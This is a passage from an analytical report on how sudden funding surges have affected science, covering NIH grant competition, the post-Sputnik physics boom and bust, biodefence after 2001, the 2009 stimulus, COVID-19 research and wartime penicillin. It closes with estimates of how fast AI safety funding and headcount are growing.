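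The administration's budget request for 2027 would extend upfront payment to all new and renewed project grants. AAMC warns that an immediate switch would drastically reduce the number of grants NIH can make. For example, an agency with a flat budget that makes 25 four-year grants a year has 100 running at any time. In the first year after the switch, it still owes three-quarters of its budget to old grants, and each new one costs four times as much upfront, so it can afford only about 6. It can make 12 or 13 in the second year, about 19 in the third, and 25 a year from the fourth year on, when it no longer owes anything on earlier grants. Over the transition, it makes 37 or 38 fewer grants than it would have under the old system, or about a year and a half's worth.

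## Did competition push researchers toward safe projects?

When NIH turns down four applications in five, scientists may change what they propose as well as how often they apply. Bourne thought they were giving up risky, creative projects for "sure things" that conservative reviewers would fund. He considered this the worst consequence of the competition for grants, though harder to quantify than the others.

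Alberts and colleagues (2014) made the same argument in more detail in *Rescuing US biomedical research from its systemic flaws*. Two of those colleagues, Kirschner and Varmus, had called for rapid budget growth in 1992, so they were partly describing the results of their own advice.

### From endless growth to safe proposals

Alberts and colleagues begin with the expectation, formed after the Second World War, that biomedical research would keep growing quickly. Universities hired and built accordingly, and successful scientists usually trained many more researchers than were needed to replace them. From about 1990, demand for grants grew much faster than supply, and the gap widened after 2003. Panels had to choose among proposals that were often very good, and they favored scientists who could guarantee results over those with potentially path-breaking ideas. Applicants responded by proposing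 work that was unlikely to fail. Young scientists stayed close to their postdoctoral work, and older ones kept using methods that had worked for them.

Alberts and colleagues call this hypercompetition, meaning competition for grants and posts so intense that it harms the research it is supposed to select. They say it also left scientists less time to think and led panels to overvalue projects with an obvious medical use, while the pressure to publish in prestigious journals tempted people to cut corners and exaggerate.

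They wanted the government to add a five-year projection to its yearly budget, universities to admit fewer doctoral students, and NIH to make many more awards for original work without asking for extensive preliminary results. They also favored a bigger budget but thought it would not be enough, because the system has no built-in regulator and quickly absorbs any increase. According to *Strategies from UW-Madison for rescuing biomedical research in the US*, about 30 scientific leaders who considered these proposals agreed on the problems but not on the solutions.

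Alberts and colleagues based their diagnosis on long experience and many conversations, and did not measure how much risk scientists took before or after 2003. They also said NIH could fund a percentage of applications in the low teens, but its overall success rate was close to 20%.

Still, scarcity could hurt unusual projects even if no reviewer became more timid. Suppose three reviewers mark proposals out of ten, and the agency ranks them by average mark. A solid proposal gets 8, 8 and 8. A bolder one gets 10, 10 and 3, for an average of about 7.7. If the agency has enough money for every proposal averaging at least 7.5, it funds both. If a tighter budget raises the cutoff to 8, it funds only the solid one.

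### An old complaint

Scientists were complaining about cautious reviewers long before the doubling. Sampat describes a 1976 internal NIH study that was positive about peer review overall, but noted that some scientists thought it favored "traditional, conservative, orthodox research". According to the study, NIH chose safe projects partly because its funds were limited. In 1997 NIH made innovation one of the criteria for judging applications. In 2003 the National Research Council reported that high-risk proposals still did poorly, and suggested a separate authority to fund them, modelled on DARPA, the Pentagon's agency for speculative research.

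The 2003 complaint doesn't fit easily with the argument by Alberts and colleagues that scarce funding makes researchers cautious. The doubling was just ending, and grants for new projects were no harder to win than they had been before it began. If scarcity were the only cause of caution, the complaint should have faded.

Reviewers could be cautious, but their caution did not always stop risky work. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2009) describes how Mario Capecchi, a scientist at the University of Utah, asked NIH to support three projects in 1980. The reviewers liked the two that built on his earlier work and told him to drop the third, an attempt to alter chosen genes in mammalian cells. NIH gave him the grant anyway, and he put almost all his effort into the third project. Within four years he had strong evidence that the method worked, and in 2007 he shared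 the Nobel Prize for it. He later wrote that his NIH funding would have ended abruptly if he had not obtained that evidence in time.

A grant proposal is an imperfect guide to what a scientist does with the money, and the research may be bolder than the proposal. Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso report that many NIH grantees propose research that is already well developed, because panels insist on preliminary results. These scientists may have money left over for newer work. Rosbash (2016), in *Five suggestions for substantial NIH reforms*, complains of "disingenuous statements about intended projects" in grant applications.

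Some caution probably comes from judging research before anyone has done it. *Why ex post peer review encourages high-risk research* (2021) explains why proposals often contain low-risk science by comparing this kind of review with review of finished work. People also seem to be cautious with research money in general. In *The Risk of Caution* (2022), Carson, Graff Zivin and colleagues asked participants which hypothetical research projects they would fund. Most chose the safer projects, even though the financial rewards favored riskier choices. Neither explanation depends on grants being unusually scarce.

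### Reviewers and tight budgets

There is little direct evidence on whether the amount of money available affects caution. *Choose Your Moments* (Carson, Graff Zivin and Shrader) found that scientists prefer to fund projects on which reviewers disagree, and that those who know the subject best are the most enthusiastic about them. This preference shrinks as budgets tighten but does not disappear. The shrinkage supports one part of the argument, that reviewers choose more safely when they can fund less.

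Part of the problem may be that proposals are ranked by their average score, which hides disagreement among reviewers. Carson, Graff Zivin and Shrader estimate that taking experts' preferences into account would change marginal funding decisions for 10% of projects, worth billions of dollars a year.

Applicants have good reason to avoid risky projects. *Does Peer Review Penalize Scientific Risk Taking?* (Azoulay and Greenblatt, 2025) examined more than 100,000 R01 grants from 1980 to 2015 and found that NIH renewed riskier grants at markedly lower rates, especially for new investigators. It measured risk in four ways, including how far scientists moved from their earlier work and how much they stood out from others in their field. Some of the penalty may reflect risky projects that failed, but a scientist who needs a renewal to keep a laboratory open still has to consider the chance of failure.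 The result combines years when funding was scarce with years when it was plentiful, so it does not show whether scarcity made the penalty worse.

If scarcity made review panels more cautious, they might also have favored scientists who already had a lot of funding. *On the Biomedical Elite* (Katz and Matter, 2017) found little sign of a sudden shift. The best-funded 10% of NIH's principal investigators had 38.9% of its research money in 2005 and 40% in 2010. Funding inequality between investigators had been rising since 1985, well before the doubling.

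### How new are the ideas that NIH supports?

Packalen and Bhattacharya (2020), in *NIH funding and the pursuit of edge science*, compared how often novel and conventional biomedical papers had NIH funding. (Bhattacharya became director of NIH in 2025.) They searched the titles and abstracts of more than 24 million papers for terms from a medical vocabulary of more than 5 million, dated each term by the year it first appeared in the database, and classified each paper by its newest terms. A paper that mentions a recently discovered gene would count as trying out a new idea, while one that uses only old terms would count as conventional. The funding comparison included only papers whose first author was based in the United States.

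Between 2010 and 2016, NIH supported more than 60% of the work that built on ideas 10 to 25 years old. It supported only about 50% of the work that used very recent ideas, and about the same share of work that used only long-established ones. Work on the newest ideas was less likely to have NIH funding than work on well-established ideas, which had not been true in the 1990s.

This decline fits the argument of Alberts and colleagues, but Packalen and Bhattacharya acknowledge that papers reflect what scientists propose as well as what NIH chooses. They suggest that panels may have become more cautious or worse at recognizing new ideas, that the ideas of the 2000s may have been less fruitful than those of the 1990s, or that scientists may have felt bound to plans that were already old when the money arrived. Other funders may also have become more willing to support new work. Because the study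 compares whole decades, it cannot show whether the change began when the doubling ended.

Slower grants could produce the same pattern even if no one had become more cautious. Once most scientists had to resubmit a proposal to win funding, an idea that was new when they first proposed it would be older by the time the paper appeared. Scarce funding would still have done harm, but the remedy would be to speed up decisions rather than to make reviewers more willing to take risks.

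New vocabulary is also only a rough sign of risk, since safe projects can use fashionable new terms and risky projects don't have to. NIH's apparent preference for novel work also depends heavily on which subjects it funds. Packalen and Bhattacharya (2018) calculated in *Does the NIH Fund Edge Science?* that if NIH had funded work on basic and clinical ideas at equal rates, it would have funded novel and traditional science equally often.

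### Scientists who could afford to fail

The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a nonprofit, funds scientists on very different terms from an R01. It usually appoints them for five years and renews most of them at least once. It chooses people rather than projects, so scientists can change direction when an idea fails. If it drops someone, it pays for two more years while they look for other support. The first review is lenient. Hughes ended 15.5% of appointments after the first term and 28.3% of the rest after the second.

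Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso compared 73 scientists whom Hughes appointed between 1993 and 1995 with 393 winners of prestigious early-career prizes, who still needed grants from NIH or elsewhere. Because Hughes does not choose scientists at random, they gave more weight to prize winners who resembled its investigators before the appointments.

| Papers published after appointment | Hughes investigators, relative to similar prize winners |
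|---|---|
| All papers | 39% more |
| Among the most-cited 5% in the life sciences | 55% more |
| Among the most-cited 1% | 97% more |
| Ranked below their own least-cited earlier paper | 35% more |

The Hughes investigators pulled ahead only four or five years after their appointment, by which time a typical NIH grant would have come up for renewal.

The change in Hughes investigators' subject matter is better evidence that they took more risks than their extra flops are. Compared with the prize winners, they worked on newer topics, and their later papers shared about 10% fewer keywords with their earlier ones. Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso see the extra flops as a sign of risk-taking, but the investigators published 39% more papers and 35% more flops, so flops made up about the same share of their work as before. This comparison is rough, because the two figures come from different methods.

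Money is the most obvious rival explanation. Hughes investigators had lavish budgets, and per dollar they published no more papers than NIH grantees. Their laboratories may also have attracted more adventurous students. The blog Nintil calls the effect "perhaps too good to be true" and questions whether the approach would work beyond a narrow elite. Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso also say it is unclear how easily the program could grow. Hughes investigators also still compete for NIH grants. Rosbash, who has Hughes support himself, reported in 2016 that more than 80% of them held one.

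Even so, the study is good evidence that the terms of a grant affect how willing scientists are to explore. It is much weaker evidence about the effect of scarce funding, because both groups worked through the same boom and the start of the plateau. Short grants with strict renewals could discourage risk whatever share of applications is funded.

### Crowded fields

A field may also become conservative because it is large, even if its grants are easy to win. Chu and Evans (2021), in *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, studied 90 million papers from 1960 to 2014, in 241 subjects, and the 1.8 billion citations to them. They suggest two ways that publishing a very large number of papers could hold back new ideas. Readers and reviewers who can't keep up judge new work by how it relates to papers they already know, so scientists write with those papers in mind. And when many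 new ideas appear at once, they compete for attention, and none spreads far enough to become established.

Worry about the overload at NIH goes back to at least 1958. According to Sampat, an official report that year noted that the agency's review system was meant for a small number of small grants.

Chu and Evans found that attention was more concentrated in larger fields. When electrical engineering grew from about 10,000 papers a year to 100,000, the share of citations going to the most-cited 1% of papers rose from 8.6% to 16.7%. The share going to the bottom half fell from 43.7% to just over 20%. Larger fields also published fewer disruptive papers, meaning papers that later scientists tend to cite without citing the work they built on:

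| Papers published in the field that year | Share that were disruptive | Share that were highly disruptive |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 49% | 8.8% |
| 10,000 | 27% | 3.6% |
| 100,000 | 13% | 0.6% |

The list of leading papers also changed less in large fields. Chu and Evans compared the ranking of each field's 50 most-cited papers from one year to the next. The correlation was 0.25 in fields with 1,000 papers a year and 0.74 in fields with 100,000.

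Large fields tend to be old, though, and a field might settle on a set of classic papers simply because it has matured. Chu and Evans concede in *Supplementary Information for Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science* that they cannot rule this out. When they compare each field with itself and allow for the passage of time, a tenfold increase in papers raises the correlation by only 0.09. The unadjusted figures imply about 0.25, so almost two-thirds of the apparent effect disappears. Some of the effect seems real, because experienced scientists also cited the most famous papers more often as their field grew.

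A stable list of famous papers does not prove that a field has stagnated. Since 1982 the most-cited paper in molecular biology has been a 1976 paper on measuring small quantities of protein. Scientists who cite it are mostly crediting a useful method, and Chu and Evans accept that molecular biology has progressed.

The NIH doubling was probably too small to cause much crowding. If it increased the number of papers by about 5%, as the research on individual laboratories suggests, the adjusted estimate implies the correlation would rise by about 0.002. Even doubling the number of papers would raise it by less than 0.03. Crowding is more of a concern for a small field that grows tenfold.

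Crowding grows as funding rises and more people join a field and publish, and it lasts as long as the field stays large. Scarcity begins when applications grow faster than grants. More money relieves scarcity for a while but adds to crowding. At NIH, applications outgrew grants mainly after 2003, so scarcity is the more likely cause if research there did become more cautious after the doubling. It would have added to a caution that scientists had been complaining about since at least 1976.

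## Did sudden surges in other fields end the same way?

American physics had a bigger boom than biomedicine and a much worse bust. In 1971, the profession's main job service, run by the American Institute of Physics, had 53 jobs for 1,053 physicists looking for work. David Kaiser, a physicist and historian at MIT, has reconstructed how that happened, and in *Booms, Busts, and the World of Ideas* (2012) he compares the episode to a speculative bubble.

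### Physics before and after Sputnik

American universities awarded about 150 physics doctorates a year just before the Second World War, according to Hecht's *Postwar Employment Bubble Bursts*. The number doubled every 1.7 years from 1945 to 1951, while the government paid for veterans to study and the armed forces funded nearly all academic physics research (96% in 1949 and 98% in 1954, according to Kaiser's 2020 *Cold War Classroom*). President Eisenhower cut military research in 1953, and the number of doctorates stayed at 500 to 600 a year for the rest of the decade.

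Americans had been worrying about Soviet scientists for several years before the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957. Two Russian émigrés, Nicholas DeWitt at Harvard and Alexander Korol at MIT, had studied Soviet technical education at research centers that the CIA secretly funded. DeWitt's figures seemed to show the Soviet Union producing two to three times as many science and engineering graduates as the United States. Both men warned against taking such comparisons at face value, mainly because so many Soviet students took their courses by mail, and Korol refused to print the two countries' numbers side by side.

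Officials, journalists and physicists repeated the ratio without the warnings. Hans Bethe, a former president of the American Physical Society, used it in radio talks without knowing where it came from. Kaiser checked DeWitt's tables and found that the ratio holds only for engineering, agriculture and health combined, with science and mathematics left out. Replacing agriculture and health with science and mathematics shrinks the Soviet advantage by a factor of ten. In physics, the United States was ahead by two to one.

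In 1958 Congress passed the National Defense Education Act, which provided about $1 billion for education in fields Congress considered important for defence. The act paid for about 1,750 new graduate fellowships a year, when American universities were awarding only 2,500 doctorates a year in engineering, mathematics and the physical sciences. The number of universities offering physics doctorates rose from 78 in 1960 to 148 in 1970. Hecht reports that the number of new physics doctorates rose from about 500 a year to about 1,600 over the same decade.

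In 1964 the American Institute of Physics reported that the country had had 17,300 trained physicists for some 29,000 physics-related jobs in 1960, and predicted that the gap would reach 20,000 by 1970. Employers really had been short of physicists. But the forecast was right only if the government kept paying for the jobs, and the market turned within a few years:

| Year | Jobs on offer | Applicants | Applicants per job |
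|---|---|---|---|
| 1962 | 514 | 449 | 0.9 |
| 1968 | 253 | 989 | 4 |
| 1970 | 63 | 1,010 | 16 |
| 1971 | 53 | 1,053 | 20 |

The 1970 figures come from Hecht and cover a single conference, and the others come from Physics Today (2018). The figures somewhat exaggerate the crisis, because physicists also found work in other ways. Physics Today reported in 1969 that 30% of job seekers with new doctorates had received no offers, so most had at least one.

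Universities lost research money for several reasons. Pentagon auditors decided that basic research had given the military a poor return. The Vietnam War was consuming money, and protesters wanted military research off campus. In 1969 Congress barred the Pentagon from funding research without a direct military use, although it later relaxed the rule. Universities also lost students when the government stopped exempting graduate students from the draft.

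By the end of the 1970s, the number of new physics doctorates had fallen to about 1,000 a year, which Hecht calls a 37% drop. Kaiser, using National Science Foundation data, puts the drop at 47% by 1980, which would mean fewer than 900 a year. Doctorates in all fields together fell by only 8%. Many physicists moved into optics or computing, and others took temporary research posts. According to Physics Today, postdocs became more common partly because of this crash.

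Kaiser prefers the idea of a bubble to the cobweb model, in which students choose careers based on current salaries. He points out that decades of such models have never accurately forecast the supply of and demand for scientists. That is a fair complaint, but the bubble idea doesn't provide forecasts either. The bubble idea also explains the rise better than the fall. Exaggeration helped win the money, but the jobs were real while the government paid for them, and they disappeared when it cut back. NIH's budget only levelled off after 2003, which helps explain why biomedicine never had a year like 1971.

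Other countries had similar science without the same boom. In Britain, physics doctorates in the decade after Sputnik grew at exactly the same rate as doctorates in general.

### Crowded classrooms

*Quantum Legacies* (Kaiser 2020) argues that the boom also changed what physicists learned and studied. In the 1930s Robert Oppenheimer taught quantum mechanics at Berkeley to about two dozen students at a time. Nearly a fifth of his lecture notes dealt with what the theory meant, such as what happens during a measurement. By the mid-1950s a typical graduate course had 40 to 60 students, the largest had more than 100, and most professors taught the theory as a set of techniques for calculation.

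The best evidence comes from comparing departments in the same years. Kaiser read lecture notes from large and small courses in the early 1950s and found that courses with three times as many students spent one-fifth the share of their time on conceptual questions. Military work does not explain the difference. Lothar Nordheim had directed physics research at a nuclear weapons laboratory and was about to join the hydrogen bomb project, yet he began his 1950 course for a dozen students at Duke with the theory's paradoxes. Freeman Dyson, who had nearly three times as many students at Cornell, told his class he would not follow the textbook closely because it had "too much philosophy".

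Exams changed too, because essays take longer to mark than calculations. Stanford's physicists replaced essay questions with problems and even considered true-or-false tests. Their yearly intake of graduate students then fell from 37 in 1969 to 16 in 1972. In 1972, 40% of their exam problems included short answers or essays, nearly twice the earlier proportion. This reversal makes it more likely that class size caused the changes in exams, although universities also changed in other ways in the early 1970s.

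One of Kaiser's examples is weaker. He contrasts two respected textbooks, Leonard Schiff's practical one, which became the standard, and David Bohm's more philosophical one, which no publisher reissued in Bohm's lifetime. But Bohm's book might have done badly even with small classes, because he had refused to name names to a congressional committee hunting for communists, lost his post at Princeton and left the country.

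Crowding also affected research, though the evidence here is a single case. In the early 1950s Berkeley dismissed a young theorist whose work the department chair considered perfectly adequate. The chair said explicitly that the reason was the theorist's subject, quantum field theory, which didn't divide easily into thesis projects. The department had more than 200 graduate students who needed such projects.

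Kaiser does not think physics declined. The homework in later editions of Schiff's book would have stumped leading physicists a decade or two earlier. Students became much better at calculating and spent less time on what the calculations meant. After the crash, some physicists returned to those questions. According to Physics Today, Kaiser argues elsewhere that their work eventually led to advances in quantum information science.

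The journals also became hard to use, an early case of the crowding that Chu and Evans later measured across science. The *Physical Review*, the leading American journal, grew from under 5,000 pages in 1951 to more than 30,000 in 1974. Kaiser describes its editor advising subscribers to tear out the articles they wanted and throw the rest away. For years, senior physicists resisted dividing the journal because they wanted physics to remain a single subject. The editors split it into four in 1970, the year submissions stopped growing.

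### Alarm, boom and bust

In his 2014 book *Falling Behind?*, the demographer Michael Teitelbaum found a similar sequence five times since the Second World War. Each time, somebody warned of a shortage of scientists, the government spent more, and a downturn followed. Harris (2014), in *Scientific booms and busts*, and Holt (2015), in a review also titled *Falling Behind?*, both reviewed the book favourably.

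Physics went through the cycle again beginning in the 1980s. President Reagan increased military research, and from 1986 the National Science Foundation warned that the country would be short of 675,000 scientists and engineers by 2010. Kaiser notes that the forecast was based only on the supply of scientists, not on demand. New physics doctorates climbed almost to their old peak, then fell by 26% after the Cold War ended. After angry hearings in Congress, the foundation closed the division that had made the forecast.

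Teitelbaum includes the NIH doubling in his list. According to Harris, he traces it to a 1991 report by the physicist Leon Lederman, who wanted federal research funding to double repeatedly. The doubling only loosely fits his pattern, because the senators who supported it talked mostly about cures, and few of them claimed that the country lacked biologists. Evidently a field can have a boom and a bust without a false alarm about shortages, as long as funding rises quickly and then stops rising.

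The pattern is also weak evidence that any particular alarm is wrong, as Teitelbaum himself accepts. Holt, a physicist and former congressman, adds that the alarmists' proposals, such as better schooling, may be sensible even when their numbers are unsound.

### Biodefence after 2001

AI safety has more in common with surges aimed at an urgent problem, where the funder wants particular results soon and must recruit many researchers from other fields. American biodefence is the most obvious example. In the autumn of 2001, shortly after the September 11 attacks, letters containing anthrax spores infected 22 people, five of whom died. The government then funded research on vaccines, drugs and tests for the germs that terrorists might use. Much of the money went to the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID), part of NIH.

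| Budget year | NIAID biodefence ($ million) | Other NIAID research ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 42 | 1,999 |
| 2002 | 187 | 2,153 |
| 2003 | 1,162 | 2,445 |
| 2004 | 1,600 | 2,542 |
| 2005 | 1,658 | 2,646 |
| 2006 (estimate) | 1,664 | 2,695 |

NIH's biodefence budget rose 38-fold in three years and then stayed level, whereas its total budget had taken five years to double (NIAID, *Open Letter in Science Regarding NIH Biodefense Funding*, 2005).

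NIAID published the figures to answer a protest. In March 2005, 758 scientists who reviewed or received NIH grants signed an open letter to Zerhouni, the NIH director, which the molecular biologist Richard Ebright had organized. They argued that biodefence was pulling money, institutions and researchers away from germs that mattered more to public health. They compared grants from 1996 to 2000 with grants since 2001 and found that those mentioning likely bioweapons had risen from 33 to 497, while those on harmless model microbes had fallen by 41% and those on other disease-causing microbes by 27%. Miller reports in *NIH scientists criticize agency* that 77 of NIH's own scientists then joined the protest, and that Zerhouni agreed to meet the organizers.

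NIAID replied that the signatories had miscounted. Their second period was eight months shorter than the first, but correcting for that still leaves falls of about 32% and 16%. NIAID's more serious objection was that they had looked at grants from only four review panels, while 21 panels were reviewing grants on bacterial physiology in 2000 and 30 in 2004. Some of the missing grants had probably gone through other panels. Across all panels, NIAID was funding more work on bacterial physiology than before, although that total seems to include biodefence.

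NIAID also said the biodefence money was additional, because the government had already decided to give it to someone, and without it NIH would have received about $1.5 billion less in 2003. That is plausible, and the budget for other research did keep growing. But the number of NIAID project grants outside biodefence fell from 3,478 in 2003 to an estimated 3,280 in 2005. NIAID blamed rising costs and a flat budget, which squeezed all of NIH after the doubling. NIAID had also begun paying for some older work on anthrax and plague out of biodefence money, which changed what each category included.

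On balance, the signatories showed that biodefence grew much faster than the rest of microbiology, but not that it took money from other microbiology. It may still have drawn some researchers away. NIAID did not deny that researchers were changing subject, but said that they were still adding to knowledge of infectious disease and that biodefence had also created openings for young scientists.

### What the biodefence money bought

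The number of papers rose, but by much less than the funding. Dias and colleagues, whose study *Pathogen Security* summarizes, counted research papers for each million dollars of grants before and after 2002:

| Subject | Papers per $1 million before 2002 | After 2002 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthrax | 17 | 3 |
| Ebola | 14 | 6 |
| *Klebsiella*, a microbe outside the new security rules | 26 | 17 |

The security rules made research slower and more expensive, since laboratories needed background checks, guards and special facilities. But the number for *Klebsiella* also fell by a third, so some of the decline had other causes. Work on a vaccine or drug costs more per paper than basic research, and laboratories that had just received large grants had not finished spending them. The figures suggest that fast growth was inefficient, but they don't show how much of the inefficiency came from speed.

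NIAID built up capacity quickly. According to *Emerging Infectious Diseases*, in the first three years of the surge it funded at least 60 major initiatives, including eight regional research centers and the construction of 11 high-security laboratories. Researchers also sequenced the genomes of all the germs in the most dangerous category.

New medicines were harder to develop. In 2011 a Nature report, excerpted in *Marchands d'anthrax*, listed a stockpile of 20 million doses of smallpox vaccine and nearly 29 million of anthrax vaccine, but found few people satisfied with its six drugs, which dealt with only three threats. *The pharmaceuticalisation of security* later counted 11 new products in the stockpile and about 80 in development. The Pentagon did worse with a $1.5 billion programme to find treatments that would each work against many germs. *The rise and fall of bioterrorism research*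 (The Lancet Infectious Diseases, 2012) reported that the programme had brought no new antibiotic into human trials, and that its three drugs in trials each worked against a single germ.

The Combating Terrorism Center estimates that the government spent about $60 billion on biodefence in the decade after the attacks. NIAID's research accounts for roughly a quarter of that. The rest covers a wide range of activities, and analysts differ on which ones count as biodefence. Sell and Watson (2013), for example, include any programme with significant biodefence goals. Counting later attacks can't show whether the spending was worth it, because there might have been no major attack even without it.

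Biodefence did not crash as physics did. The Department of Homeland Security's science budget fell from $1.3 billion in 2006 to about $700 million in 2011, according to Scientific American's *Science after 9/11*, and the subject faded from scientific conferences. But NIAID renewed its regional centres in 2009, with up to $455 million over five years, and NIH replaced them with a related programme in 2014. One of the replacement centres helped develop remdesivir, which became the first drug American regulators approved for COVID-19. NIAID had defined the field broadly enough for the work to remain useful when the original threat receded.

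### The price of changing direction

Funders have to pay scientists to move to unfamiliar topics. Myers (2020), in *The Elasticity of Science*, estimated how much, using NIH competitions that reserved money for a chosen topic. He measured how similar each topic was to scientists' earlier work and looked at who applied. Getting scientists to change direction even slightly took a substantial amount of money. However, the targeted grants also attracted more productive scientists, which may have more than made up for the extra cost.

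His results concern scientists who could still win ordinary grants in their own field. They would presumably switch topics for less money if a threat frightened them or their usual funding collapsed. His estimates also come from single competitions in normal years. A funder that tries to move a large part of a field at once will soon run out of people whose work is already close to the new topic.

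### The two-year stimulus of 2009

In February 2009, during the financial crisis, Congress gave NIH $10.4 billion to spend within two years, to create jobs as well as knowledge. This added about a sixth to NIH's normal budget in each of those years. Everyone knew when the money would end. NIH used much of it for two-year grants, which would not need money from later budgets, and for equipment and buildings.

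NIH received more than 20,000 proposals for one new type of stimulus grant and funded fewer than one in 20. Few scientists had to change field, since NIH also used the stimulus money for ordinary proposals that had narrowly missed funding. *Project selection in NIH* (Park, Lee and Kim, 2015) found that projects funded by the stimulus led to fewer and less influential papers than those funded from the regular budget. This could be because NIH had already picked the best proposals, but the stimulus projects were also shorter, which might explain some of the difference.

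Because the stimulus had a known end date, it did not leave NIH with earlier commitments to fund. But laboratories still had staff to pay when the two-year grants ran out, and many scientists applied for regular grants. Applications rose 8% in 2011, and NIH's success rate fell to 17.7%, from 20.6% in 2010. NIH also made fewer awards that year, so the end of the stimulus was only part of the cause. The drop was small compared with the one after the doubling.

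### COVID-19

The pandemic drew more scientists to a new subject in less time than any earlier surge. *The rapid, massive growth of COVID-19 authors in the scientific literature* (Ioannidis et al., 2021) counted about 210,000 papers by some 720,000 authors up to August 2021, with contributions from all 174 branches of science it examined. Congress gave NIH nearly $5 billion in emergency money, but most of these authors received none of it. They switched to COVID-19 because the problem was urgent, or because it dominated journals and conversations with colleagues.

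Some of the best results of Covid research came within months. American regulators authorized the first vaccine in December 2020, eleven months after Chinese scientists published the virus's genome. The US government spent more than $10 billion on vaccines through Operation Warp Speed, which paid companies to build factories and make doses before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked. In Britain, a single large trial, RECOVERY, began in March 2020 and showed by June that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, cut deaths among patients on ventilators by about a third.

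Much of the other work was of little use. Two officials at the US drug regulator, Bugin and Woodcock (2021), reviewed trials of COVID-19 treatments and found that only about 5% of the patient groups were in randomized trials large enough to give a clear answer. Hospitals had started thousands of small trials instead of joining a few big ones. In *The pivot penalty in research*, Hill and colleagues (2025) found that papers have less impact the further their authors have moved from their earlier work, including in COVID-19 research.

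The successes relied on scientists who had spent years on closely related problems. They had worked on mRNA vaccines for decades and on other coronaviruses since SARS in 2003. Money let them do many steps at once, but it could not have created their expertise in 2020.

Most COVID researchers had another subject to return to, so the end of the surge did not leave many of them unemployed. Pandemics remained a threat, but the funding did not last. In August 2025 the US health department cancelled 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth nearly $500 million.

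### Penicillin and the wartime model

The most encouraging case is American medical research during the Second World War. In 1941 the government set up the Committee on Medical Research, part of the wartime science agency that Vannevar Bush ran. Sampat, drawing on his work with the economist Daniel Gross, calls this the first serious federal funding of medical research. The committee spent only about $25 million, and its results included mass-produced penicillin, blood substitutes and malaria treatments.

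Unlike NIH, which lets scientists choose their own projects, the committee decided with the military which problems mattered and looked for people to solve them. It paid for everything from laboratory work to clinical trials and manufacturing, and passed results between groups that would otherwise have worked separately. Most of the money for wartime science went to a few leading institutions. This caused resentment, but those institutions already had experienced staff, so the committee could start without first training a new generation.

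Penicillin suited this approach. Alexander Fleming discovered it in 1928, and by 1941 scientists at Oxford had shown that it could cure infections in people. The remaining problem was making enough of it. Government scientists in Illinois found better ways to grow the mould, and drug companies learned to grow it in huge tanks. According to the American Chemical Society, American output rose more than 300-fold, from 21 billion units in 1943 to more than 6.8 trillion in 1945. The committee also backed a large effort to make penicillin by chemical synthesis, which failed. With a war on, paying for both routes was better than waiting to see which would work.

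The success probably had causes besides management. Bush stressed that the wartime advances depended on basic research from before the war. Cassius Van Slyke, who ran NIH's first grants, wrote in 1946 that researchers had often had to give up fundamental work during the war and ignore promising "bypaths", which he thought often lead to more important findings. Central direction would help less in a field where researchers do not yet know what they need to build.

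The committee's work ended in an orderly way. It was temporary from the start, most of the scientists had university posts to go back to, and NIH took over the remaining contracts. The wider wartime effort also had lasting benefits. Gross and Sampat (2023) found in *America, Jump-started* that places with more wartime research contracts kept producing more patents for decades.

### Which surges people remember

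| Surge | Size and speed | Who did the work | Main results | Ending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physics after Sputnik | New doctorates tripled in ten years | Mostly new students | A much larger profession | Funding cuts and a jobs crisis |
| Biodefence | NIAID budget up 38-fold in three years | Microbiologists and newcomers | Stockpiles and secure laboratories, but few new drugs | A long plateau |
| 2009 stimulus | $10.4 billion in two years | Existing NIH applicants | More grants, with fewer papers from each | A planned stop and a modest squeeze |
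| COVID-19 | Some 720,000 authors in under two years | Scientists from every field | Vaccines within a year, and many uninformative trials | Most returned to their own subjects |
| Wartime medicine | About $25 million in total | Established scientists and companies | Penicillin at scale | A planned closure |

A funder can't estimate how often surges fail from these five cases, because well-known cases are a biased sample. Economists and historians usually study a surge because something went wrong afterwards, so people cite failed booms most often. American physics grew faster between 1945 and 1951 than it did after Sputnik. That growth then levelled off for most of a decade, while employers were still short of physicists, but people who warn about rapid funding seldom mention it. With emergencies, the bias is towards successes. People remember penicillin and the COVID-19 vaccines better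 than the attempt to synthesize penicillin or the thousands of trials that settled nothing.

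## How fast is money for AI safety growing, and who can spend it?

AI safety is a much smaller field than biomedicine or postwar physics, so one large donor can change it within a year or two. By one estimate, the number of people working on it full-time grew from about 400 in 2022 to 1,100 in 2025, or about 40% a year, which is faster than NIH's budget grew during the doubling.

### Counting the people

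The 2025 figure comes from a list of organizations. Its compiler found them with web searches and an AI research tool, then looked at their websites and estimated how many people at each worked on AI safety. The estimates added up to about 620 people in technical research, such as testing AI models or studying how they work internally, and 489 in policy, governance and advocacy.

Some of the growth since 2022 is probably due to better counting. The earlier estimate had only 100 people in policy and advocacy, but organizations that already existed in 2022 account for nearly 300 of the 489 on the newer list. Some of those organizations will have hired since then, but 100 still looks too low. The technical figures are more consistent, rising from 300 to 620, or about 27% a year.

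The list still leaves out many people. It includes only 40 technical safety researchers at Anthropic, which employs 5,300 people, and 15 at OpenAI. It also omits many Chinese groups, as well as academics who do safety research without calling it that. It has 10 technical staff at one Berkeley center, but a researcher there put the number at 18. Other errors inflate the total. The list includes 25 people at a Cambridge institute where, according to someone who works there, perhaps a quarter of the work is relevant, and one organization appears twice. The omissions are probably larger, so 1,100 is best read as a rough count of people at organizations known for AI safety.

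### Grants so far

Donors gave about $9 million for AI safety in 2017, according to *Grantmaking for AI safety*, a guide from the careers-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours. That total must leave out a $30 million grant to OpenAI the same year. The largest donor since then has been Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. It gives mainly through the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025.

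Coefficient Giving's grants for technical safety research rose from $40 million in 2024 to more than $140 million in 2025. *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* gives its 2024 total as $168 million when security and the training of new researchers are included. In May 2026 its staff wrote in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* that they expected to direct about $1 billion from Good Ventures to AI work that year, plus money from dozens of other donors. The $1 billion is a forecast and covers more kinds of work than the earlier totals, so the figures don't give an exact growth rate. But even a large error would leave growth far above the 15% a year that strained NIH.

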